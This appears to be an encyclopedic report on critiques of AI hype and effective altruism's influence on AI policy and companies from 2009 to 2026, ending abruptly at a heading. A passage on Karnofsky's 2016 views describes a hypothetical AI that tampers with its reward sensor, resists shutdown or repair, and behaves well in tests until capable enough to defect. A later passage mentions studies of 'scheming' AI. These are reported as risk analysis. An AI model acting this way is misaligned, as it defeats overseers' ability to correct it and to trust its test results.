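# Critiques of AI hype and effective altruism in technology policy: their influence on government and industry, 2009–2026

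## Terms, actors and the five charges critics make

Since about 2015, the heads of several AI companies, some prominent researchers and a small group of wealthy donors have argued that advanced AI will soon transform human society and might destroy it. These arguments have helped companies raise money and have influenced government policy. Critics dispute the arguments, the motives of the people who make them, or both. These critics include scholars who study algorithmic discrimination, writers for socialist magazines, venture capitalists, officials in Donald Trump's administration, and people who work on AI safety. Many of them criticize effective altruism in particular, a movement that has helped fund and staff research on AI catastrophe.

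### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Two Oxford philosophers first formulated it, according to Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). It measures the good done per dollar or per hour. A typical exercise compares how much charities spend to prevent one death and directs money to those that spend the least. Jamil's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) credits donors who follow charity evaluators such as GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, a figure that rests on GiveWell's own estimates. According to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), the movement grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online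 communities, and its causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI safety became a major focus later, particularly among longtermists.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, give a milder version, that a person alive in the far future should count for as much as a person alive today. The argument from the milder version to the stronger one rests on arithmetic. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity survives this century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation, about three times GiveWell's total to date. An objector can dispute the trillion, doubt that anyone could know they had changed the odds by one in a million, or deny that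 merely possible people count like actual ones. None of these objections rules out concern about AI risk, because someone who thinks AI may kill the people now living can worry about it without accepting longtermism.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bristow and colleagues point out that some scholars also use "existential" for threats to particular people or communities, so two speakers can use the word to mean different things. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also vary. This report uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes it as AI able to perform any intellectual function a human can. A forecast of AGI by a given year could therefore come true under the first definition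 but not the second.

### AI safety, AI ethics and the accelerationists

AI safety is the research and policy field that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is the research and advocacy field concerned mainly with documented harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of controlling machines, which a community worried about existential risk later took up.

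Bristow and colleagues argue that the quarrel stems from a disagreement about probability. AI safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers think this is negligibly likely, or impossible, for the foreseeable future. That disagreement leads to disputes about urgency and funding, and to each side's suspicion that the other is arguing in bad faith. Their values also differ, as safety researchers lean utilitarian and count future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who carry the heaviest burdens now. Even so, Bristow and colleagues regard the two-camp picture as a caricature, since people on both sides distrust the companies and support many of the same rules.

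Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible with little regulation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares an accelerationist manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with texts from two research organisations. Andreessen treats regulation and pessimism as the enemy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants international controls and an "off switch". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms, wants the communities that AI affects to be able to refuse it. A comparison of three texts cannot show how many people hold each position.

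### Hype, and how expectations steer money

Hype means claims about a technology's power or imminence that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or policy support. People can make such claims sincerely. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives a narrower definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that researchers play a central part in producing hype, and warns that overestimates can expose the public to harmful products, narrow the range of research and lead to misguided policy. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, examined company websites, statements by Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles, and found that privileged insiders and a media frenzy together drove the excitement about chatbots.

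Sociologists had a theory of how promises drive technology long before ChatGPT. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argued that promises give technical ventures their momentum, especially while there is no useful product and investors must keep paying. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to found a field on the idea. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) explains that a promise draws investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promised thing more likely to arrive. In AI, for example, a laboratory might announce that AGI is near. Investors then pay for data centres, researchers change jobs, and ministers who are afraid of falling behind offer subsidies or hold back rules. The laboratory is now far richer and builds a better system, which appears to confirm the announcement.

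So a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true, and its success in raising money is no evidence that it was right. Belsunces Gonçalves adds the idea of "deep hype", a promise of civilisational change so distant and vague that nobody can check it now. Ordinary hype tends to end in disappointment, whereas deep hype can keep attracting money. His argument is strongest against forecasts without dates, but many claims about AI do have dates and can be checked when those dates arrive.

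Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. The usual worry is a licensing scheme that a large company can afford but a start-up cannot. The definition also covers a network of donors who shape the rules to advance their own cause.

### Criticism that spreads hype

Critics of a technology can end up helping to advertise it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech (Vice, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*), called this "criti-hype": criticism that depends on a technology's hype and feeds it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives an example. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But research contradicts the theory behind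 such software, that outward expressions reveal inner feelings in a uniform way. A ban on police use at protests would address the senator's concern but leave the software in use in hiring and criminal investigations, where it also does harm. By warning that the software is accurate, the senator would also have backed the vendor's claim that it works.

Sharma recommends first asking whether a system can do its job at all. Vinsel has since extended the complaint to academics like himself. In a 2024 essay, which Critical Studies of Education & Technology summarised in *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that researchers who criticise the harms of technology often study the newest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect what is hurting people now.

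The argument works only if the company's claim is false, a condition its users sometimes forget. Emotion recognition fails at its task, so a critic who repeats the sales pitch spreads an error. But if a system can do what its maker claims, a critic who repeats the claim is accurate. A warning about advanced AI can therefore flatter AI companies without being criti-hype, and classifying it requires checking whether the claimed capability is real.

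### The five charges and their tests

In 2023, AI executives and researchers signed a public statement about extinction risk. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker told Popular Science, in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, that such talk also distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms. These are three separate charges, and each needs its own evidence. Critics make two more, one about donors and one about ideology.

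| Charge | Who makes it | What they tend to want from government |
|---|---|---|
| The claims about advanced AI are unfounded | AI ethics scholars, sociologists of hype, Trump officials | Scholars: rules for AI already in use. Officials: fewer rules |
| The claims distract from present harms | AI ethics scholars, digital-rights groups, some technology executives | Scholars and rights groups: action on bias, surveillance and labour |
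| The claims serve the companies that make them | AI ethics scholars, digital-rights groups, venture investors | Rights groups: tougher rules for large firms. Investors: no licences that shut out start-ups |
| Private donors have bought undue influence on policy | Left-wing writers, conservative journalists, Trump officials | Left: less power for the rich. Officials: no slowdown |
| The underlying ideology is harmful or undemocratic | Philosophers, left-wing writers, Trump officials, dissenters within AI safety | Dissenters: firmer limits on AI companies. Officials: faster development |

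Critics use "unfounded" in two senses. Some doubt that AI will soon be very capable, while others accept that but doubt that it will be dangerous. AI ethics scholars tend to doubt both. Andreessen welcomes powerful AI but rejects the claim that it will be dangerous. The claim about capability is easier to test, because anyone can compare a dated forecast with what systems could do on that date. Testing the claim about danger would require evidence of how advanced systems behave when their goals conflict with instructions, and whether safeguards hold as the systems improve.

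Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). Weak papers do not make the risk small, though, and much AI safety work appears outside peer-reviewed journals. Surveys of experts show what researchers believe but are weak evidence of whether they are right. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from AI researchers about how such polls frame their questions and about the funding links behind them.

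The distraction argument assumes that attention is scarce, so that a headline or grant about extinction means one fewer about discrimination. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former senior Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics who have made it. The argument would gain support if coverage, funding or legislation on present harms fell as talk of extinction rose, while growth in both would count against it. The charge also depends partly on the first one, because if the danger is real and large, attention to it is a matter of priorities, and calling it a distraction assumes what the critic has yet to prove. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics have also used the charge against the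 Trump administration, calling its attack on EA a distraction from public concern about AI.

A more pointed accusation is that AI companies benefit commercially from fear of their product. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and chose to call for more research into the harm their product did. He argues that AI companies emphasize a future harm so that present harms look small and only the companies seem fit to manage the danger. He thinks it more likely that executives each noticed the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it. His starting observation, that the industry advertises its own product as lethal, is about equally consistent with cunning and sincerity.

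This charge can be about intent or about effect. Internal documents could establish intent, as could warnings that change with a firm's commercial needs. Alexander answers the claim about intent by arguing that unaffiliated experts are just as worried and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His evidence does not address effect. According to Bristow and colleagues, extinction talk can help firms whatever anyone intends, because it makes the product sound powerful, attracts recruits and investors, and may bring rules that burden smaller rivals. Testing that claim requires evidence of what firms actually gained from the talk, including which laws passed and who benefited from them.

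Critics on the left and right both object to how effective altruism's donors use their money. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. From the right, Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a piece in a Stanford student newspaper, alleges that effective altruists used political committees, philanthropies and research groups to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. Scribner reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, calls the organisations a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Grant records can show who paid whom, but showing influence takes further evidence, such as a policy that changed after donor-funded staff arrived and that officials would otherwise have left alone. Calling that influence "undue" also requires a comparison, and the obvious one is with what AI companies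 spend on the same officials. Coordination is normal among advocates, so concealed funding or undeclared conflicts of interest would be more damaging.

The charge about ideology is partly moral, so data cannot fully settle it. Crary criticizes the movement's moral philosophy, which ranks actions by the measurable good they produce. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA a dangerous cult. Other critics group it with other techno-utopian creeds under the acronym TESCREAL. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian" during the administration's campaign against EA in September 2026. Writing from within the AI safety community, Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has become too open to handing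 the future to AI.

Evidence can help answer some of these questions, such as whether officials acted on longtermist reasons or on ordinary ones that would have led to the same policy, whether elected bodies had a say, and how many members hold the views in question. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that many effective altruists, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

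### Where the charges collide

A founder who now warns that AI might end humanity may have given the same warning years before starting an AI company. If the warning is unfounded, the founder may well have got it from a harmful ideology, but the early warnings are hard to explain as a trick to sell a product that did not yet exist. Stronger evidence that the founder is a true believer therefore weakens the case that the warning is a calculated lie. A critic who calls the same person both a fanatic and a cynic has to say which part of the founder's conduct each label explains.

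Barkett combines parts of both views. He compared two essays from autumn 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Although the firms compete and have different cultures, he found the same message in both essays, that AGI is coming whatever happens and the firms building it are indispensable. He concludes that the message comes partly from the firms' position and that telling it helps create the authority their leaders exercise, so even a sincere founder can gain power from it. Two essays are thin support for a claim about a whole industry, and Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the likeness. He argues that disclosure rules might be enough if the message were only public relations, but that if it produces the firms' authority, the remedy has to give outsiders a way to contest that authority.

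The critics' policy demands also conflict. Kayser-Bril wants strict rules on the AI that companies already sell, and thinks talk of extinction helped them escape such rules. Sacks thinks the same talk is producing rules that will handicap the United States against other countries, so he wants fewer. Williams shares the distrust of effective altruists and wants people outside the movement to lead the effort to stop the AI companies.

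## 2009–2022: Philanthropy builds the AI safety field and helps fund AI companies

### From malaria nets to machine intelligence

Effective altruism began with charity for the world's poor. In 2009, as Forlini recounts, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities.

Concern about AI began in other circles. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many prominent researchers credit his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into AI safety, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Most academics ignored the subject for years.

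Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, set out the standard version of this worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). If someone built a machine far more intelligent than people, it might use that intelligence to get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. If its behaviour then turned out to be incompatible with human well-being, nobody could correct it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out that the machine would not have to be conscious or hostile. Each step is conditional, so a reader could accept the logic and still think such a machine was centuries away.

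Holden Karnofsky was not initially convinced that AI risk was an important issue. He ran Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which spent the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a brief initial review by the charity evaluator he had co-founded, described it only as plausible that machines would do many or all human mental tasks this century. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had long assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and were not bothering to reply. He dropped that assumption after getting to know more of them and seeing how they received Bostrom's book. He wrote on the Open Philanthropy blog that what he had once thought "a strange preoccupation of the EA community" now looked like an important issue that the community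 had spotted early.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had already announced in May that the subject would be a major priority that year. He wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated with moderate confidence that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10%. He was much surer that the chance exceeded 1%, and thought it quite plausible that the technology was over a century away. He argued from expected value that even a 10% chance justified a large bet, because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on the problem.

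Karnofsky worried about misuse of AI by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents. As an example of an accident, he described a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal. In a video game, it learns to play well. A more capable system operating in the real world might instead tamper with its own reward sensor, then resist anyone who tried to switch it off or repair it. It might behave perfectly in every test until it was capable enough to find that strategy. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

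He also saw a risk that he was in an "echo chamber" made up of his closest advisers and the effective altruism community. To check, his team asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but most of the researchers had not thought much about the question, and a few well-known ones who seemed likely to be hostile declined to talk. The team therefore probably undercounted the opposition.

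In 2016, Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI at that time would probably do no good and might do harm. He also feared that people paid to discuss AI's dangers would have an incentive to exaggerate them. These views count against the claim by some critics that the movement's donors set out from the start to impose a slowdown.

### The OpenAI grant

The sums were small at first. By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, including $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old.

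Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) is the fullest early statement of the argument for influencing AI developers from inside. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares in return for the grant. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" its partnership with OpenAI, much more than on how OpenAI would use the money.

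Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, the organisations that built it would matter far more than those that only studied its risks. It could confidently name only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were trying to build it, had top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. It thought a funder close to one of them could get it to do safety research, raise that research's standing among AI scientists, and have a voice in policy discussions as transformative AI approached. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

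Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Objections came within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which is consistent with the $7.5 million total of autumn 2016. MIRI, whose only work was studying the risk, got $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

 

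Hoffman's main argument was that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously an endorsement from the leading funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy had hoped to lend legitimacy to safety research, but by this argument it was also lending legitimacy to a company racing to develop AI.

An anonymous contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed part of this, saying that OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered the seat as a friendly invitation and would not have minded a refusal, and that the grant did not bring OpenAI into existence. The claim about the grant seems right, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. But a laboratory that can easily do without a donor's money has little reason to give way to the donor, so the argument also weakens the case that the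 seat gave Open Philanthropy much influence.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would judge its partnership with OpenAI by whether it led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The forum contributor could say only that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leadership to spend time on safety and governance, and that it is hard to isolate one board member's influence. Karnofsky later acknowledged the view that OpenAI had done net harm by speeding up AI and the hype around it. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

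### A think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy directed its next very large AI grant to policy analysis. In January 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Georgetown promised nonpartisan advice on AI and national security in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

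Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It argued that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and that well-advised officials would take those dangers seriously. It again listed premature regulation among the risks of the grant. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding directors, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

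The grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He moved to the White House in early 2021. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million that January and another $38.9 million in August, bringing the total past $100 million. It evidently valued the institution apart from its founder by then. Effective altruist donors also paid for policy fellowships. CSET and the fellowships gave these donors a lasting presence in Washington well before most politicians had an opinion about AI.

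### Anthropic and the FTX money

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and she had been its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime donor to work on existential risk, led the round, and Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took part. Unlike the OpenAI grant, this was an investment from which the backers could profit. Scribner cites *Time* magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, and adds that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

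Open Philanthropy had sought influence through a seat at somebody else's laboratory, but Anthropic's founders now sought it by running their own. They held that some dangers appear only in large systems, so studying those dangers requires building such systems. When Anthropic raised a further $580 million in 2022, it cited research showing that language models' abilities can change abruptly as the models grow, and said this demonstrated the need to study safety "at scale". But the strategy adds another competitor, and Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might skimp on precautions.

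Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's 2022 round. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. FTX's stake cost roughly $500 million, or about 70% of what Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. Bankman-Fried was by then effective altruism's most famous donor. When he was a student, MacAskill had encouraged him to earn a fortune and give it away.

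He also spent heavily on politics. Federal records show about $40 million in donations for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, and he later said he had given Republicans a similar amount through channels that hid his name. Protect Our Future, a political committee he financed, spent more than $10 million on one Democratic House primary in Oregon. Its candidate, Carrick Flynn, had worked on AI governance at Oxford but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Flynn lost the race, in which opponents accused a cryptocurrency billionaire of trying to buy the seat. Many people in politics probably first heard of effective altruism through that race.

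FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. That autumn, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that tested its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who had helped run the fund, added a note to the prize announcement saying the team had resigned and nobody was likely to be paid. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. The bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

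Bankman-Fried had been the movement's standard bearer, as Scribner writes, and his conviction damaged its reputation. Critics asked whether a philosophy that ranks actions by their expected results had helped him excuse theft. His case alone cannot settle that, since many people commit fraud without holding such a philosophy. It did show that prominent effective altruists had vouched for a donor they had not checked well enough. The movement's influence on AI outlasted the scandal. Its largest funder had never depended on FTX, and Anthropic had already received Bankman-Fried's investment.

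### The first critics

The best-known early attack on longtermism came from Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent about ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety. In essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021, Torres argued that longtermism is dangerous because it weighs the suffering of living people against trillions of imagined future lives, which makes almost any present disaster look minor if humanity recovers and almost any sacrifice look justified if it protects the future. Many longtermists reply that they accept moral limits on what anyone may do to bring about a good outcome. This reply addresses the fear that longtermism could justify atrocities better than it addresses the concern about priorities, because a funder can move a grant from malaria to AI without violating those limits.

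In a *Wired* article at the end of November 2022, weeks after the FTX bankruptcy, the computer scientist and DAIR founder Timnit Gebru argued that wealthy effective altruists had used prizes, student groups and career advice to make a particular brand of AI safety prestigious. She objected that the same donors had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which she said were racing to build ever larger models that were already doing harm.

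The funding record supports her claim about who paid, but how much difference the money made varies by company. OpenAI had other backers and would very likely have grown without Open Philanthropy. The money mattered more to Anthropic, since most of its early capital came from FTX and much of the rest came from people who feared AI catastrophe.

Torres and Gebru later worked together, and in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* they described more broadly the ideologies they hold responsible. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres told Hendrix (2024) that Yudkowsky had been integral to DeepMind's founding and funding, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. Evidence about particular people and meetings could confirm the first claim, but the second is much harder to support. Google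 researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had commercial reasons to develop it whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the field

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who had previously studied technology policy in China, noticed in 2022 that a small, close-knit community was about to receive a great deal of Bankman-Fried's money. She and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) set out to describe that community. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

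*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) centres on the idea that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues observed how this community behaves on its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, a method they describe as ethnography. They illustrate their idea with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers in the evenings. Eventually the student realises that the community behind these choices is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

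They examined four places where this happens.

**Forums and career advice.** Newcomers encounter the field's ideas online and learn which jobs are supposed to matter most. Members then take jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. Some forums are selective. According to Transformer, even professional alignment researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum.

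Members of the effective altruism movement forecast when AGI will arrive and estimate how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People can easily repeat these numbers without their qualifications. For example, Karnofsky stated how much he trusted his 10% estimate, but a reader can pass on the figure without that statement.

Much AI safety research circulates as preprints or forum posts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

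**Prize competitions.** Funders use prizes to publicize the questions they think are important and to pay outsiders to work on them. The Future Fund also used its prize to invite disagreement. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest on its own assumptions about AI, which drew 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 award for a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalist forecasters rated the danger from AI far lower than specialists did.

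According to Ahmed and colleagues, these practices reinforce one another. Alarming forecasts present the problem as urgent, career advice leads graduates to work on it, and their papers inform later forecasts.

The study helps to explain how an unusual set of beliefs reached so many influential people so quickly, but it cannot show whether the beliefs are true. Climate scientists also train together, cite each other and compete for the same grants, and this does not refute their findings. The study does affect how much weight to give agreement among researchers. If ten researchers estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe, an outsider has ten judgements to go on if they worked independently, but only one if nine of them got the figure from the tenth. Some people in the field know this. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, asked experts to answer from their own model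 of the world and to avoid deferring to others.

People who took the community's money did not necessarily share its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors accepted Future Fund money to get out of a term's teaching and never asked about the ideas behind it. Other people wore the movement's merchandise and said they liked the community but did not agree with everything. In 2022 she had wondered whether the community might dissolve within a year, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

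Her most serious complaint was about disclosure. She said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. This is a real fault, but a few forum posts cannot show how common it is. Open Philanthropy's account of its OpenAI grant, by contrast, disclosed even which of the people involved lived together.

The special issue was also insular. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called this process "supportive" and said earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the powerful. Friendly review may well have helped good papers get published, but critics object to the same practice among AI safety researchers.

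### Insularity as the field's own members see it

People inside the field have made much the same criticism as Ahmed. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity among the movement's mistakes, along with too much abstract reasoning, messages that backfired and neglect of policy work.

Transformer traced the close ties among the people who build, test, fund and help to regulate AI. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has hired from the frontier companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism. It grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties do not prove that anyone distorted a result, but people in these roles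 often know each other socially, so an outsider has trouble telling an independent check from a favour.

Insularity may also distort the research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, and other researchers complain that newcomers to it rediscover methods already in the academic literature. A group of scientists compared studies of "scheming" AI, which secretly pursues its own goals, with experiments 50 years ago on teaching language to apes, in which the researchers badly wanted the apes to talk. The group wanted stricter methods because it thought the risk deserved serious study.

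The researchers can reasonably reply that peer review is slow and not very good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewers in computer science are so overworked that some have ChatGPT do their reviews. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would keep publication fast while adding some outside scrutiny. Researchers would share their work publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that people outside the community could challenge their claims.

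Groupthink may lead the non-profit groups to exaggerate the danger of AI, but pressure inside companies can lead researchers to understate it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to clear. Another former employee, a researcher, said OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

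## 2023–2025: Extinction warnings and the charge that they distract from present harms

### Two open letters and a speech

Before 2023 the argument about AI and extinction mostly involved researchers, donors and a few critics. It reached a much larger public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not quickly agree to a pause, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

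The open letter raised concerns beyond extinction. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda or automate all the jobs, as well as whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It called for watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and new regulators. Almost 32,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) reported that some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor and had given it about $4.2 million in 2021.

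The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). No major laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence of 22 words said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman signed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google. No leader of Meta signed. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its release.

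The one-sentence statement was easier for executives to sign because it committed them to nothing. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use. But politicians quoted the statement itself, which mentioned only extinction.

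The most prominent of those politicians was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who read out the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 (von der Leyen, 2023). She then asked for the AI Act, the EU's draft law on AI, to be passed as soon as possible. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and offered start-ups time on Europe's public supercomputers. She also spoke approvingly of voluntary safety rules that seven companies had accepted in the United States.

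### The critics reply

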